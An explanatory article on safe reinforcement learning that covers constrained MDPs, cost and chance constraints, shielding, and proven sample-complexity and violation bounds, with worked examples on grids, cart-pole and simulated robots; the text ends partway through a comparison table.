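# Safe reinforcement learning beyond gridworlds and mazes: samples, running time and performance on control tasks

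## What safe reinforcement learning asks for, and how its cost is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then return a new state and a number called the reward, and this repeats until the episode ends. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide to Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice tasks, gives the example of a computer game, where the agent sees the screen and presses a button, and the score changes. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

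Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions, falls or overheated motors, within a limit while the agent pursues reward. Researchers first showed many of the methods on gridworlds and mazes, which are small maps of squares with at most a few hundred states, so a computer can list every situation the agent could meet. Whether the same methods remain practical for a balancing pole or a walking robot depends on what one means by "safe" and on which resource one measures, such as samples or running time.

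### Reward under a cost limit

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends, with some element of chance, only on the present state and action. It also has a cost, which the model keeps separate from the reward. The agent has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\right]\le b .$$

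Here π is the policy, H is the horizon (the number of steps in an episode), r and c are the reward and the cost of taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, and b is the cost limit. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows π. Many papers also multiply later terms by powers of a discount factor below 1, so that distant steps count for less. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem for several costs, each with its own limit.

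One could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement illustrates the drawback with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is set before training and the pay per trip turns out to be high, reckless driving becomes the most profitable policy. The constrained version fixes an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine during training until the car meets that rate. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this constrained form as the field's main formalism. It is also easier for engineers to debate how many collisions per thousand trips are acceptable than how many points a collision is worth.

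### What the limit does and does not rule out

The CMDP limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit even if some episodes end badly. Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip per episode and can take either of two routes. The fast route earns 10 points on average but ends in a crash on one trip in five. The slow route earns 6 and never crashes. A crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the routes earns 8 on average, with an expected cost of exactly 0.1. No other policy within the limit earns more, yet under this one the robot crashes on one trip in ten.

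A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state at all. For the delivery robot this is the same requirement, since a trip can hold at most one crash. The two come apart when harm can recur within an episode. An average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode might mean a single unsafe step in every tenth episode, or a hundred of them in one episode out of a thousand. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that links the two requirements:

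$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\text{some } s_h \text{ is unsafe}\right]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{number of unsafe steps}\right].$$

Limiting the average number of unsafe steps therefore also limits the chance of an unsafe episode. This limit can be much stricter than necessary. In the second case above, the true chance is 0.001, but the upper bound from the inequality is 0.1. Researchers often accept the extra strictness because joint chance constraints are hard to handle directly and sums are easy.

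A state-wise constraint must hold at every time step, so $c(s_h,a_h)\le w$ for each h, where w is the largest cost allowed in a single step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Letting go too early even once ruins the task, however good the robot's average over many glasses. Under such a constraint, the delivery robot must always take the slow route and gets a reward of 6 instead of a possible 8. This fits the observation of Wachi and colleagues that stricter safety usually lowers reward.

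To satisfy a state-wise constraint, the agent has to stay out of every state from which a violation has become unavoidable, so checking one step at a time is not enough. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must slow down long before the edge, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues pointed out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Much of the computation goes into finding the states to avoid.

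An intermediate requirement limits the total cost of every episode, with no averaging across episodes. Wachi and colleagues show that it reduces to a state-wise constraint if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget. For example, a robot allowed three bumps per trip only has to avoid bumping when it has none left. Tracking the budget makes the problem larger, because the number of bumps left (3, 2, 1 or 0) becomes part of the state, so a map of 81 squares has 324 states.

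### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

All of these requirements can apply to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries during training. Zhao and colleagues make this the main division of their survey. For example, suppose an agent crashes in half of its episodes at first, and its crash rate falls steadily to zero over 10,000 episodes. The final policy is safe, but the agent crashed about 2,500 times during training.

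In a simulator, crashes during training only waste time. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, where crashes can do real damage, because some things, such as how people react to a machine, are hard to simulate. But an agent that may enter unsafe states while it learns sees more of its environment, which tends to increase its reward, and its designers need to know less in advance. Staying safe from the first episode onward usually requires a model of the environment, a controller that already works, or recorded data.

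The two main families of methods roughly follow this distinction. Lagrangian and trust-region methods change how the agent learns. A Lagrangian method multiplies the cost by an adjustable multiplier, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the multiplier while the policy exceeds the cost limit, much like the moving fine in OpenAI's example. PPO-Lag, a standard baseline, adds this to the general-purpose algorithm PPO. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known trust-region method, restricts each policy update to a small region where the estimated cost stays within the limit.

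A shield checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the environment and replaces any it cannot certify as safe, without changing the learning rule. Some shields act before the agent chooses and offer it only safe actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow in which software first computes the risk of every state-action pair in a model of the environment, then blocks the risky actions at every step of training.

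The table of methods in Wachi and colleagues' survey shows this division. Most methods that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost have either no proven safety guarantee or one that holds only after convergence, once the policy has stopped changing. DOPE, a 2022 algorithm, is the only one in that group whose guarantee also holds during training. Methods for state-wise constraints usually have guarantees during training, but these depend on assumptions. Zhao and colleagues find that the assumptions behind the strongest guarantees, such as known equations of motion, are the hardest to meet for complicated machines like humanoid robots.

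### Four costs

"How expensive is safe reinforcement learning?" has at least four answers, and papers often report only one or two of them.

Samples are the episodes or environment steps an agent uses before its policy is good enough. Theorists call the number needed to find a near-optimal policy with high probability the sample complexity. Gu and colleagues listed the amount of training data among the field's five basic questions, and judged in 2022 that few studies had looked at it. Violations during training are the unsafe steps or episodes between the first episode and the last. Training time is how long the computer runs, and it should include any work done before the first episode, such as building a model or computing a shield. Computing time per action is the delay between an observation and the response to it, which has a strict limit on a physical machine. In the standard simulation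 of Hopper, a one-legged robot, actions are 0.008 seconds apart, so a safety check on a real robot with the same cycle could take no longer than that.

Methods often do better on one of these by doing worse on another. Zhao and colleagues describe several such trade-offs but give no timings. Conservative Safety Critics, a method from 2020, trains a second network to estimate how dangerous an action is, and keeps drawing new actions from the policy until the estimated danger is low enough. This check is meant to reduce violations, but it adds time to each action, on top of the heavy computation in each CPO-style update. Another method uses a learned model of how the robot moves to achieve zero violations during training. It first needs data from points spread across the whole state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

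A third approach, the implicit safe set algorithm, tests candidate actions one step ahead in a simulator and then executes a safe one. If a paper counts only the steps the agent takes, its sample count leaves out these extra simulator queries.

The trade-off is most favourable for shields on small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a robot on a 9×9 grid in 2 seconds on a desktop computer, and only the unshielded agents incurred penalties during training. However, they gave the software an exact model of the grid. When no such model is available, learning one takes samples, which should be counted too. A Lagrangian agent, by contrast, needs no model, and once trained it only runs its policy, so choosing an action takes little computation. But it violates constraints during training while the multiplier is still adjusting.

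### The test problems and their sizes

Two old control tasks come between the grids and the simulated robots. In cart-pole, a cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole attached on top by a hinge without a motor, and the agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force at each step. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible total reward is 500.

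In the mountain car task, an underpowered car starts at the bottom of a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill. According to the equations on the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, full throttle adds 0.001 to the car's velocity per step, while the steepest part of the slope subtracts 0.0025, so the car cannot drive straight up. It must first move away from the goal, up the opposite slope, to gather speed. The agent observes only position and velocity.

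Two versions of Mountain Car are in use, and their scores are not comparable. In the first, the agent chooses between accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting, loses 1 point per step, and has 200 steps. In the second, which the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page describes, the agent chooses any force between −1 and 1. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 0.1 times the square of the force at each step, and has 999 steps. An agent that pushes at full force throughout and never reaches the goal scores −99.9, while one that sits still scores 0, so early exploration can teach the agent to do nothing.

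Cart-pole and mountain car have no cost separate from the reward. In cart-pole, dropping the pole already ends the episode, and the agent stops earning reward. Studies that test safe reinforcement learning on either task therefore have to add a constraint, and the constraint differs between studies.

The simulated robots are larger. Hopper is a flat figure with one leg, and the agent sets the torque at its three joints. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page lists 11 observed numbers. Walker has two legs and six joints, and the Foundation's *Walker2D* page lists 17 observed numbers. Neither list includes how far the robot has travelled. To give a rough sense of scale, the last column of the table shows how many boxes result from cutting the range of each observed number into ten.

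| Problem | What the agent observes | Actions | Boxes at ten per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | one of 81 squares | 4 directions | 81 (no cutting necessary) |
| Mountain car | 2 numbers | 3 choices, or one force | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 4 numbers | 2 choices | 10,000 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3 torques | 100 billion |
| Walker | 17 numbers | 6 torques | 10¹⁷ |
| Camera images | one or more numbers per pixel | depends on the task | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a mere 1,000 pixel values |

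Some of the 81 squares in the first row are walls. A full description of the robot's situation also includes more than its square, because in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiment the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Their 15×9 grid had a moving opponent but no bombs, and although it was larger, its shield took only 0.6 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the smaller grid.

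The last column matters most for methods that must visit or evaluate every box. It matters less for neural networks, because they apply what they learn in one state to similar states, and because a walking robot passes through only a small fraction of the positions its joints allow. A shield can also use far less information than the agent receives. When Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the agent received only screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A robot with a camera can't read such values directly. Work such as *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) addresses this harder case, where information about danger must come from the images.

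## Proved sample requirements for problems with finitely many states

When a computer can list every state of a problem, as on a small map, theorists can prove how many samples safe reinforcement learning needs, up to constant factors. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm finds a good enough policy within a certain number of samples on every problem of a given size, except with a small failure probability δ. A lower bound means that for any possible algorithm, some problem of that size takes at least a certain number of samples. Where the two bounds agree, no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case, though some may do better on easier problems.

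The bounds describe how the number of samples grows, not the exact number needed. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the acceptable error, a bound of $\tilde{O}(SA/\varepsilon^2)$ means that doubling the number of states takes about twice as many samples, and halving the error takes about four times as many. The O means that a constant factor is left out, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are too.

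### Allowing a small excess over the limit, or none

Let $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward and cost of policy π in one episode, and let $V_r^{*}$ be the highest expected reward of any policy within the cost limit b. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy with

$$V_r^{\pi}\ \ge\ V_r^{*}-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_c^{\pi}\ \le\ b+\varepsilon .$$

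Under strict feasibility, the policy may still fall short of the best reward by ε, but it may not exceed the cost limit:

$$V_r^{\pi}\ \ge\ V_r^{*}-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_c^{\pi}\ \le\ b .$$

Despite its name, strict feasibility limits only the average cost, so the coin-tossing delivery robot satisfies it. It covers only the final policy the algorithm returns. The guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.05, up to one training run in twenty may return a policy over the limit.

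Sample requirements under strict feasibility depend on how much room the limit leaves. The Slater constant ζ measures this room as the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy:

$$\zeta\ =\ b-\min_{\pi}V_c^{\pi}.$$

The delivery robot's slow route never crashes, so ζ = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If the slow route crashed on 9% of trips, ζ would be 0.01. Costs are never negative, so ζ is at most b, and a tight limit always means a small ζ.

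### From the first bounds to matching ones

This line of results begins with *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020), which studies relaxed feasibility. Its simpler algorithm uses a generative model, a simulator that can be queried at any state and action. The algorithm samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.

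In safe reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, small errors in the estimated model can make every policy appear to violate the safety limits, even though the true problem has a safe policy. The algorithm therefore searches over all policies and all models consistent with the data for the pair with the highest reward within those limits. The true model is very likely consistent with the data, in which case the search has a solution.

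HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues proved that this takes $\tilde{O}(S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2)$ simulator samples. The number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm. For 81 states, 4 actions, 50 steps and δ = 0.05, their full formula gives a sample count only about 22% higher for 100 constraints than for one.

The bound has a factor of S², whereas ordinary problems need only S. In an ordinary problem, the best policy takes the best action in each state, given what can follow, and researchers can prove bounds by considering one state at a time. With a cost limit on the whole episode, whether a risky action is acceptable in one state depends on how much risk the policy takes in the others. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore controlled the estimation error for all policies at once, which added a factor of S. They noted that nobody had yet proved a lower bound for CMDPs, so it was unclear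 whether the extra factor was necessary.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, used a Lagrangian method to apply the sharper proofs for ordinary problems to constrained ones. While the multiplier stays fixed, the constrained problem is an ordinary one with a modified reward. They restricted the multiplier to a fine grid of values, so they had to control the error only for a finite list of ordinary problems. They also added a little random noise to the rewards so that each problem on the list has a single best action in every state.

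Their results are for discounted problems, where 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the horizon H. A discount factor γ of 0.98, for example, corresponds to about 50 steps. For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues needed

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, which is also the best possible rate for problems with no constraint at all. If a small excess is acceptable, then, a cost limit adds at most constants and logarithms to the number of samples. For strict feasibility they proved an upper bound and a lower bound of the same order:

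$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}.$$

### Why a policy with no excess takes more samples

Any estimate of a policy's cost has some error. To be sure of staying within the true limit b, an algorithm has to plan for a lower limit, b − Δ, where the margin Δ is at least as large as the error. The margin reduces the reward, and the proof has to bound this loss.

Suppose the agent follows the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise. The safest policy has an expected cost of b − ζ and the best one at most b, so the mixture's expected cost is at most b − Δ, as required. The expected reward falls by at most (Δ/ζ)·H, because an episode of H steps, each worth at most 1, can lose at most H. With a margin of 0.01, the delivery robot takes the slow route on one trip in ten and tosses the coin on the rest. Its expected cost falls from 0.1 to 0.09 and its expected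 reward from 8 to 7.8.

To lose no more than ε/2 in this way, the algorithm must keep the margin down to Δ = ζε/(2H). The cost estimate must therefore be about H/ζ times as accurate as under relaxed feasibility. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this accuracy takes about H²/ζ² times as many samples. For example, about 1,600 trips on the fast route give its 20% crash rate with a standard error of one percentage point, and reducing that error to a tenth of a point takes 160,000 trips.

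The proof in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) starts from the relaxed result and shrinks ε by a factor of order ζ(1−γ), which multiplies the sample count by 1/(ζ²(1−γ)²).

No algorithm can avoid this factor in general. Suppose episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 10. The safest policy costs 5 and earns nothing, so ζ = 5. A second policy earns 50 and costs either exactly 10 or 10.56. If it costs 10, the agent can always follow it and earn 50. If it costs 10.56, the agent can follow it only nine times in ten and earns 45. An agent that cannot tell the two cases apart must either risk breaking the limit or give up 5 points of reward it could have had. If it may lose no more than 5 points, it must know the cost to within about half a unit. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 5, it could ignore the difference, since 10.56 is well below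 the relaxed limit of 15.

Vaswani and colleagues prove their lower bound with a larger version of this dilemma. They built a family of SA + 1 problems, in each of which a tree of fixed moves leads from the start to many similar states. In one problem, all state-action pairs follow the standard pattern, while in each of the others, one pair has a slightly different probability of staying in the same state. The learner can detect the odd pair only by sampling it, and any pair could be the odd one, so it has to sample all of them many times.

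Algorithms for strict feasibility need a value of ζ to set the margin. According to Vaswani and colleagues, a learner with a simulator can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra queries. For 81 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.98, ε = 5 and ζ = 5, the extra queries are about 1% of the number required for strict feasibility.

### Learning online: the 2026 algorithm

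A generative model lets the learner jump to any state, whereas a physical robot has to travel there and may reach some states only rarely. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) conclude that an agent learning online, one episode after another, still needs no more samples than one with a generative model, at least in the order of growth.

The algorithm builds a model of the problem by counting how often each action led to each next state, with separate counts for each state and step of the episode. It updates an estimate only when the number of visits has doubled, and then uses only the visits since the last update. In a million episodes, the estimate for any one combination of state, action and step changes about 20 times. Discarding the older data limits the number of different update histories, which helps because the proof has to rule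 out bad luck in all of them.

The agent then adjusts the reward and cost of each action by a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits N behind the current estimate:

$$\text{bonus}\ =\ c_1\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}\cdot\log(1/\delta')}{N}}\ +\ c_2\,\frac{H\log(1/\delta')}{N}.$$

Here the variance is of the next state's estimated value, δ′ is a very small failure probability, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are about 51 and 60. The agent adds the bonus to the reward and subtracts a similar one from the cost. This makes rarely tried actions look more rewarding and less dangerous than they would from the data alone, which encourages the agent to try them. This choice is surprising for a safe learning algorithm, and it shows that the guarantee applies to the final policy rather than to the agent's behavior during learning.

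Because the reduced costs underestimate every plan's true cost, the agent plans with a shifted limit. For strict feasibility, it lowers the limit from b to b − ζε/(2H), using the margin derived above. For relaxed feasibility, it raises the limit to b + ε/2. The higher limit leaves some slack even when ζ is tiny, so the relaxed bound does not depend on ζ.

Planning alternates between two updates. The agent first holds the multiplier λ fixed and works backward from the last step of the episode to find the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times cost. It then raises λ if the policy's estimated cost is above the shifted limit, lowers λ if the cost is below it, and rounds λ to a grid.

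The alternation need not settle on one policy. For the delivery robot, the plan picks the fast route whenever the multiplier is below 20 and the slow route whenever it is above 20, so it keeps switching between them, and neither route alone is best. The agent therefore keeps all the policies from the alternation and follows a mixture of them, which means drawing one at random for each episode. After the last episode, the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all episodes. The guarantee applies to the average cost of this final mixture, so some of the policies in it may exceed the limit.

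Liu and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{episodes (relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{episodes (strict)}.$$

The relaxed bound matches a known lower bound for online learning without constraints. For the strict bound, the lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learners with a simulator also holds online, because a learner with a simulator can imitate an online learner by generating whole episodes. Any online algorithm that beat the lower bound would therefore also beat it with a simulator, which their proof rules out.

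One paper counts transitions and the other counts whole episodes, but the powers of H still correspond, roughly because two factors of H cancel. The 2026 setting lets the transition probabilities change from step to step, so there are H times as many to learn, but each episode also supplies H transitions.

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a single constraint, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward and cost functions, though they expect the result to extend easily to unknown ones. The algorithm takes ζ as an input. When discussing earlier work, they also say the method builds on a known safe policy whose expected cost is known, but the algorithm's listed inputs don't include one. In practice, such a policy would help in setting ζ. If a trusted controller has an expected cost of 5 and the limit is 10,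 ζ is at least 5. The paper contains no experiments, so the bounds are the only evidence for how the method performs.

### What the formulas give for 81 states

Suppose a grid has 81 states, 4 actions and episodes of 50 steps, and the highest possible reward is 50. An accepted error of ε = 5 lets the policy fall short of the best by up to a tenth of that reward. The relaxed formula then gives 81 × 4 × 50³ / 5², or about 1.6 million episodes. With a Slater constant of ζ = 5, the strict formula multiplies this by (50/5)² = 100 and gives 162 million. The table shows how both figures change with the problem.

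| Problem | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 81 states, 4 actions, H = 50, ε = 5, ζ = 5 | 1.6 million | 162 million |
| The same, with ζ = 1 | 1.6 million | 4.1 billion |
| The same, with ε = 2.5 | 6.5 million | 648 million |
| The same, with 324 states | 6.5 million | 648 million |
| The same, with H = 100 | 13 million | 5.2 billion |
| The same, with H = 100, ε = 10, ζ = 10 | 3.2 million | 324 million |
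| Cart-pole in 10,000 boxes, 2 actions, H = 500, ε = 50, ζ = 50 | 1 billion | 100 billion |

Much of the growth with the horizon comes from holding ε and ζ fixed while total rewards and costs get larger. If both stay at a tenth of the horizon, doubling the horizon only doubles the number of episodes. The extra factor for strict feasibility is (H/ζ)². With a limit of 1 unit of cost in 50 steps, ζ is at most 1, so the factor is at least 2,500. As the limit approaches zero, the strict formula grows without bound, so the problems where safety matters most tend to have the largest strict bounds.

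These figures are not forecasts, because they leave out constants and logarithms, which can be enormous. In the full formula of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, these factors multiply the sample count by about 4,000 for a problem of this size with δ = 0.05. The bonus in the 2026 algorithm is similarly conservative. With 1.6 million episodes and δ = 0.05, its second term alone exceeds 50, the highest possible reward, until an estimate rests on about 3,000 visits. The grid has 81 × 4 × 50 = 16,200 combinations of state, action and step. The data would not begin to outweigh the bonus everywhere until the agent had visited each combination that often, which would take about a million episodes even if it spread its visits evenly.

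Most problems are far easier than the worst case. The proofs must allow any state to follow any other, but a robot on a grid moves only to a neighbouring square, and a cart cannot jump from one end of its track to the other. A method that exploits such structure can need far fewer samples without contradicting the lower bound. The cart-pole row is also less reliable because dividing a continuous problem into boxes introduces errors that these theorems do not cover.

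The comparison between relaxed and strict feasibility is more informative than the absolute numbers. An engineer who can accept a small excess, or can set the limit slightly below the level that would cause harm, avoids the factor H²/ζ² in the bound. For instance, with ε = 0.5 and the limit lowered by 0.5, the relaxed guarantee keeps the policy within the original limit. However, the reward guarantee is then relative to the best policy under the lower limit, which may earn much less than the best policy under the original limit when ζ is small.

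### Problems without episodes, and limits on the chance of harm

Some systems, such as a power grid or a sensor network, run without a natural end, so designers care about the average reward and cost per step over a very long run. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, proved bounds on the number of samples needed in this case, assuming access to a generative model.

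Since there is no episode length, two other quantities take its place. The bias span L (H in their notation) measures how much the starting point can matter, as the largest difference in total reward or cost that two starting states can make beyond the long-run average. The transient time B is the longest the system takes, on average, to reach the states that it then keeps revisiting. The bounds are

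$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SA(B+L)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{SA(B+L)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right)\ \text{(strict)}.$$

Here ε and ζ are amounts per step, so they correspond to the shares ε/H and ζ/H in an episodic problem. With B + L = 50 and ε = ζ = 0.1, the formulas for 81 states and 4 actions again give 1.6 million and 162 million, now counted in single transitions. Strictness therefore increases the sample requirement by the same factor of 100.

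Wei and colleagues rely on known bounds for L, B and ζ, and on a technical assumption about how much discounted rewards and costs vary. Their lower bound for strict feasibility is also less complete than the one for discounted problems. The part that involves L holds for every algorithm, but the part that involves B holds only for algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. An algorithm that samples the informative pairs more often might need fewer samples than the part involving B implies.

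Chance constraints lead to a different form of bound. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) require the discounted total cost of a run to stay within a budget with a given probability, say 95%. This looks harder to learn than a limit on the average cost, because the probability of going over budget depends on the whole run rather than on a sum of averages.

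Lu and Yi deal with this by adding the remaining budget, rounded to a grid, to the state. The probability of overspending from any point is then the average of the same probability over the possible next points, and the algorithm can compute it backward from the end of a long but finite run. Because the true transition probabilities are unknown, each step of this calculation uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The result is an upper bound on the risk of any policy, and one set of samples serves for all policies. With ρ as a safety margin on the probability, the number of samples is of order

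$$SA\left[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right].$$

Lu and Yi proved a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm that must return a policy satisfying the chance constraint exactly. Here safety adds a second term to the number of samples needed to find a good policy, while in the strict CMDP bound it multiplies that number. For 81 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 162 million transitions. The second term adds about 6.5 million at a margin of five percentage points and equals the first only when the margin falls to one point.

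This does not mean that chance constraints are easier than strict limits on average cost. Lu and Yi note that the two safety terms are not directly comparable because their margins differ. Their algorithm also has an easier target. With an allowed risk of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, its result is compared only with policies whose risk is at most 4% in the rounded calculation, whereas the strict CMDP bound uses the best policy that meets the full limit. The algorithm returns no policy if none passes its safety test.

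The upper bound also assumes that each action can lead to only a small, known number of next states, and that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the test. Lu and Yi do not claim that any planner can do this in polynomial time, so the bound limits the number of samples but not the amount of computation.

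## Proved guarantees for safety during learning and for continuous states

Strict feasibility applies only to the final policy, so an agent can achieve it even after exceeding the cost limit in most of its training episodes. To measure performance and safety during training, theorists use two totals over the first K episodes. Regret is the reward the agent has missed compared with the best policy within the limit, and cumulative violation is the amount by which its policies have exceeded the limit.

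### Two ways to add up violations

If $\pi_k$ is the policy the agent follows in episode k, the regret is

$$\text{regret}\ =\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_r^{*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\right).$$

The violation has a net version and a stricter one:

$$\text{net}\ =\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_c^{\pi_k}-b\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{strict}\ =\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ V_c^{\pi_k}-b\right).$$

Suppose the delivery robot, whose cost limit is 0.1, makes three trips with three different policies.

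| Trip | Policy | Expected cost | Net count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow route | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | fast route | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | coin toss | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | 0.1 |

In the net count, the cautious first trip cancels the dangerous second one. Regret also cancels, because the slow route earns 2 points less than the best safe policy and the fast route earns 2 points more.

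The net count is good enough if only the total number of crashes matters, but the strict count is the right one when each trip has to be acceptable on its own, for instance because each one endangers different people. A robot that alternates between the two routes for 1,000 trips has a net violation of 0 and a strict violation of 50. It crashes about 100 times, as often as a robot that tosses the coin before every trip and has no violation on either count.

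*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proves bounds for four algorithms that start without a model and assume only that some safe policy exists. For all four, regret and violation grow at most in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on total violation is about ten times as large, and the bound on the average per episode falls to about a tenth. Two of the algorithms plan by linear programming, a standard way to optimise under linear constraints, and their bounds hold for the strict count. The other two are Lagrangian methods, which take less computation per episode, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their net violation.

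*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difference to oscillation. The individual policies may not settle within the limit, just as the delivery robot's plan keeps switching routes when the multiplier is around 20.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) damps the oscillation by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero, both scaled by a small number τ. With τ = 0.001, the delivery robot no longer jumps from one route to the other. Its share of fast trips falls smoothly from 88% to 12% as the multiplier rises from 19.99 to 20.01.

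The damping also shifts the solution. At τ = 0.001, the robot settles on the fast route for about 60% of its trips, at an expected cost of 0.12, which is over the limit. At τ = 0.0001, the cost falls to 0.102, but the policy takes longer to settle. Müller and colleagues choose τ according to the planned number of episodes and prove that the strict violation then grows more slowly than K. Their agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but a policy with an expected cost strictly below the limit must exist. In their experiments on simple problems, the violation did not grow more slowly than K with the undamped algorithms. The guarantee still allows violations, as long as the average excess per episode tends to zero.

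### Staying within the limit from the first episode

Methods that promise zero violations from the first episode start from a known safe policy, the baseline, which may earn little reward.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows such a policy and its expected cost. Its algorithm raises the estimated cost of rarely tried actions above what the data suggest, whereas the 2026 online algorithm lowers it. The agent then picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those that stay within the limit under these raised costs. With high probability, no policy the agent uses ever exceeds the limit, and regret grows with √K.

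The agent must follow the baseline until the baseline's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. Under the published formula, this takes more than 300 billion episodes for 81 states, 4 actions, 50 steps, a limit of 10 and a baseline cost of 5, even if the baseline passes through the same states every time.

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm and found that it does follow the baseline for long stretches. Their own method, DOPE, also inflates costs, but it plans with the most favorable model that fits the data, which encourages exploration. It keeps the guarantee of zero violations and lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S, which is 9 for 81 states. In that case, the bound reaches a given average regret in 1/81 as many episodes. DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods in their simulations.

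A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues works without a known safe policy, provided the agent knows a cost below the limit that some policy achieves. It plans for a lower limit at first and gradually raises it to the true one, which keeps the total violation below a constant however long training lasts. The constant applies to the net count. For the same 81-state problem, it is about 27 trillion, not counting logarithms, while no episode can exceed the limit by more than 40. Even an agent that exceeded the limit by the maximum in every episode would therefore stay within the guarantee for more than 600 billion episodes.

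| Method | What the agent must know | Violation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | nothing in advance | strict count grows with √K |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | nothing in advance | net count grows with √K |
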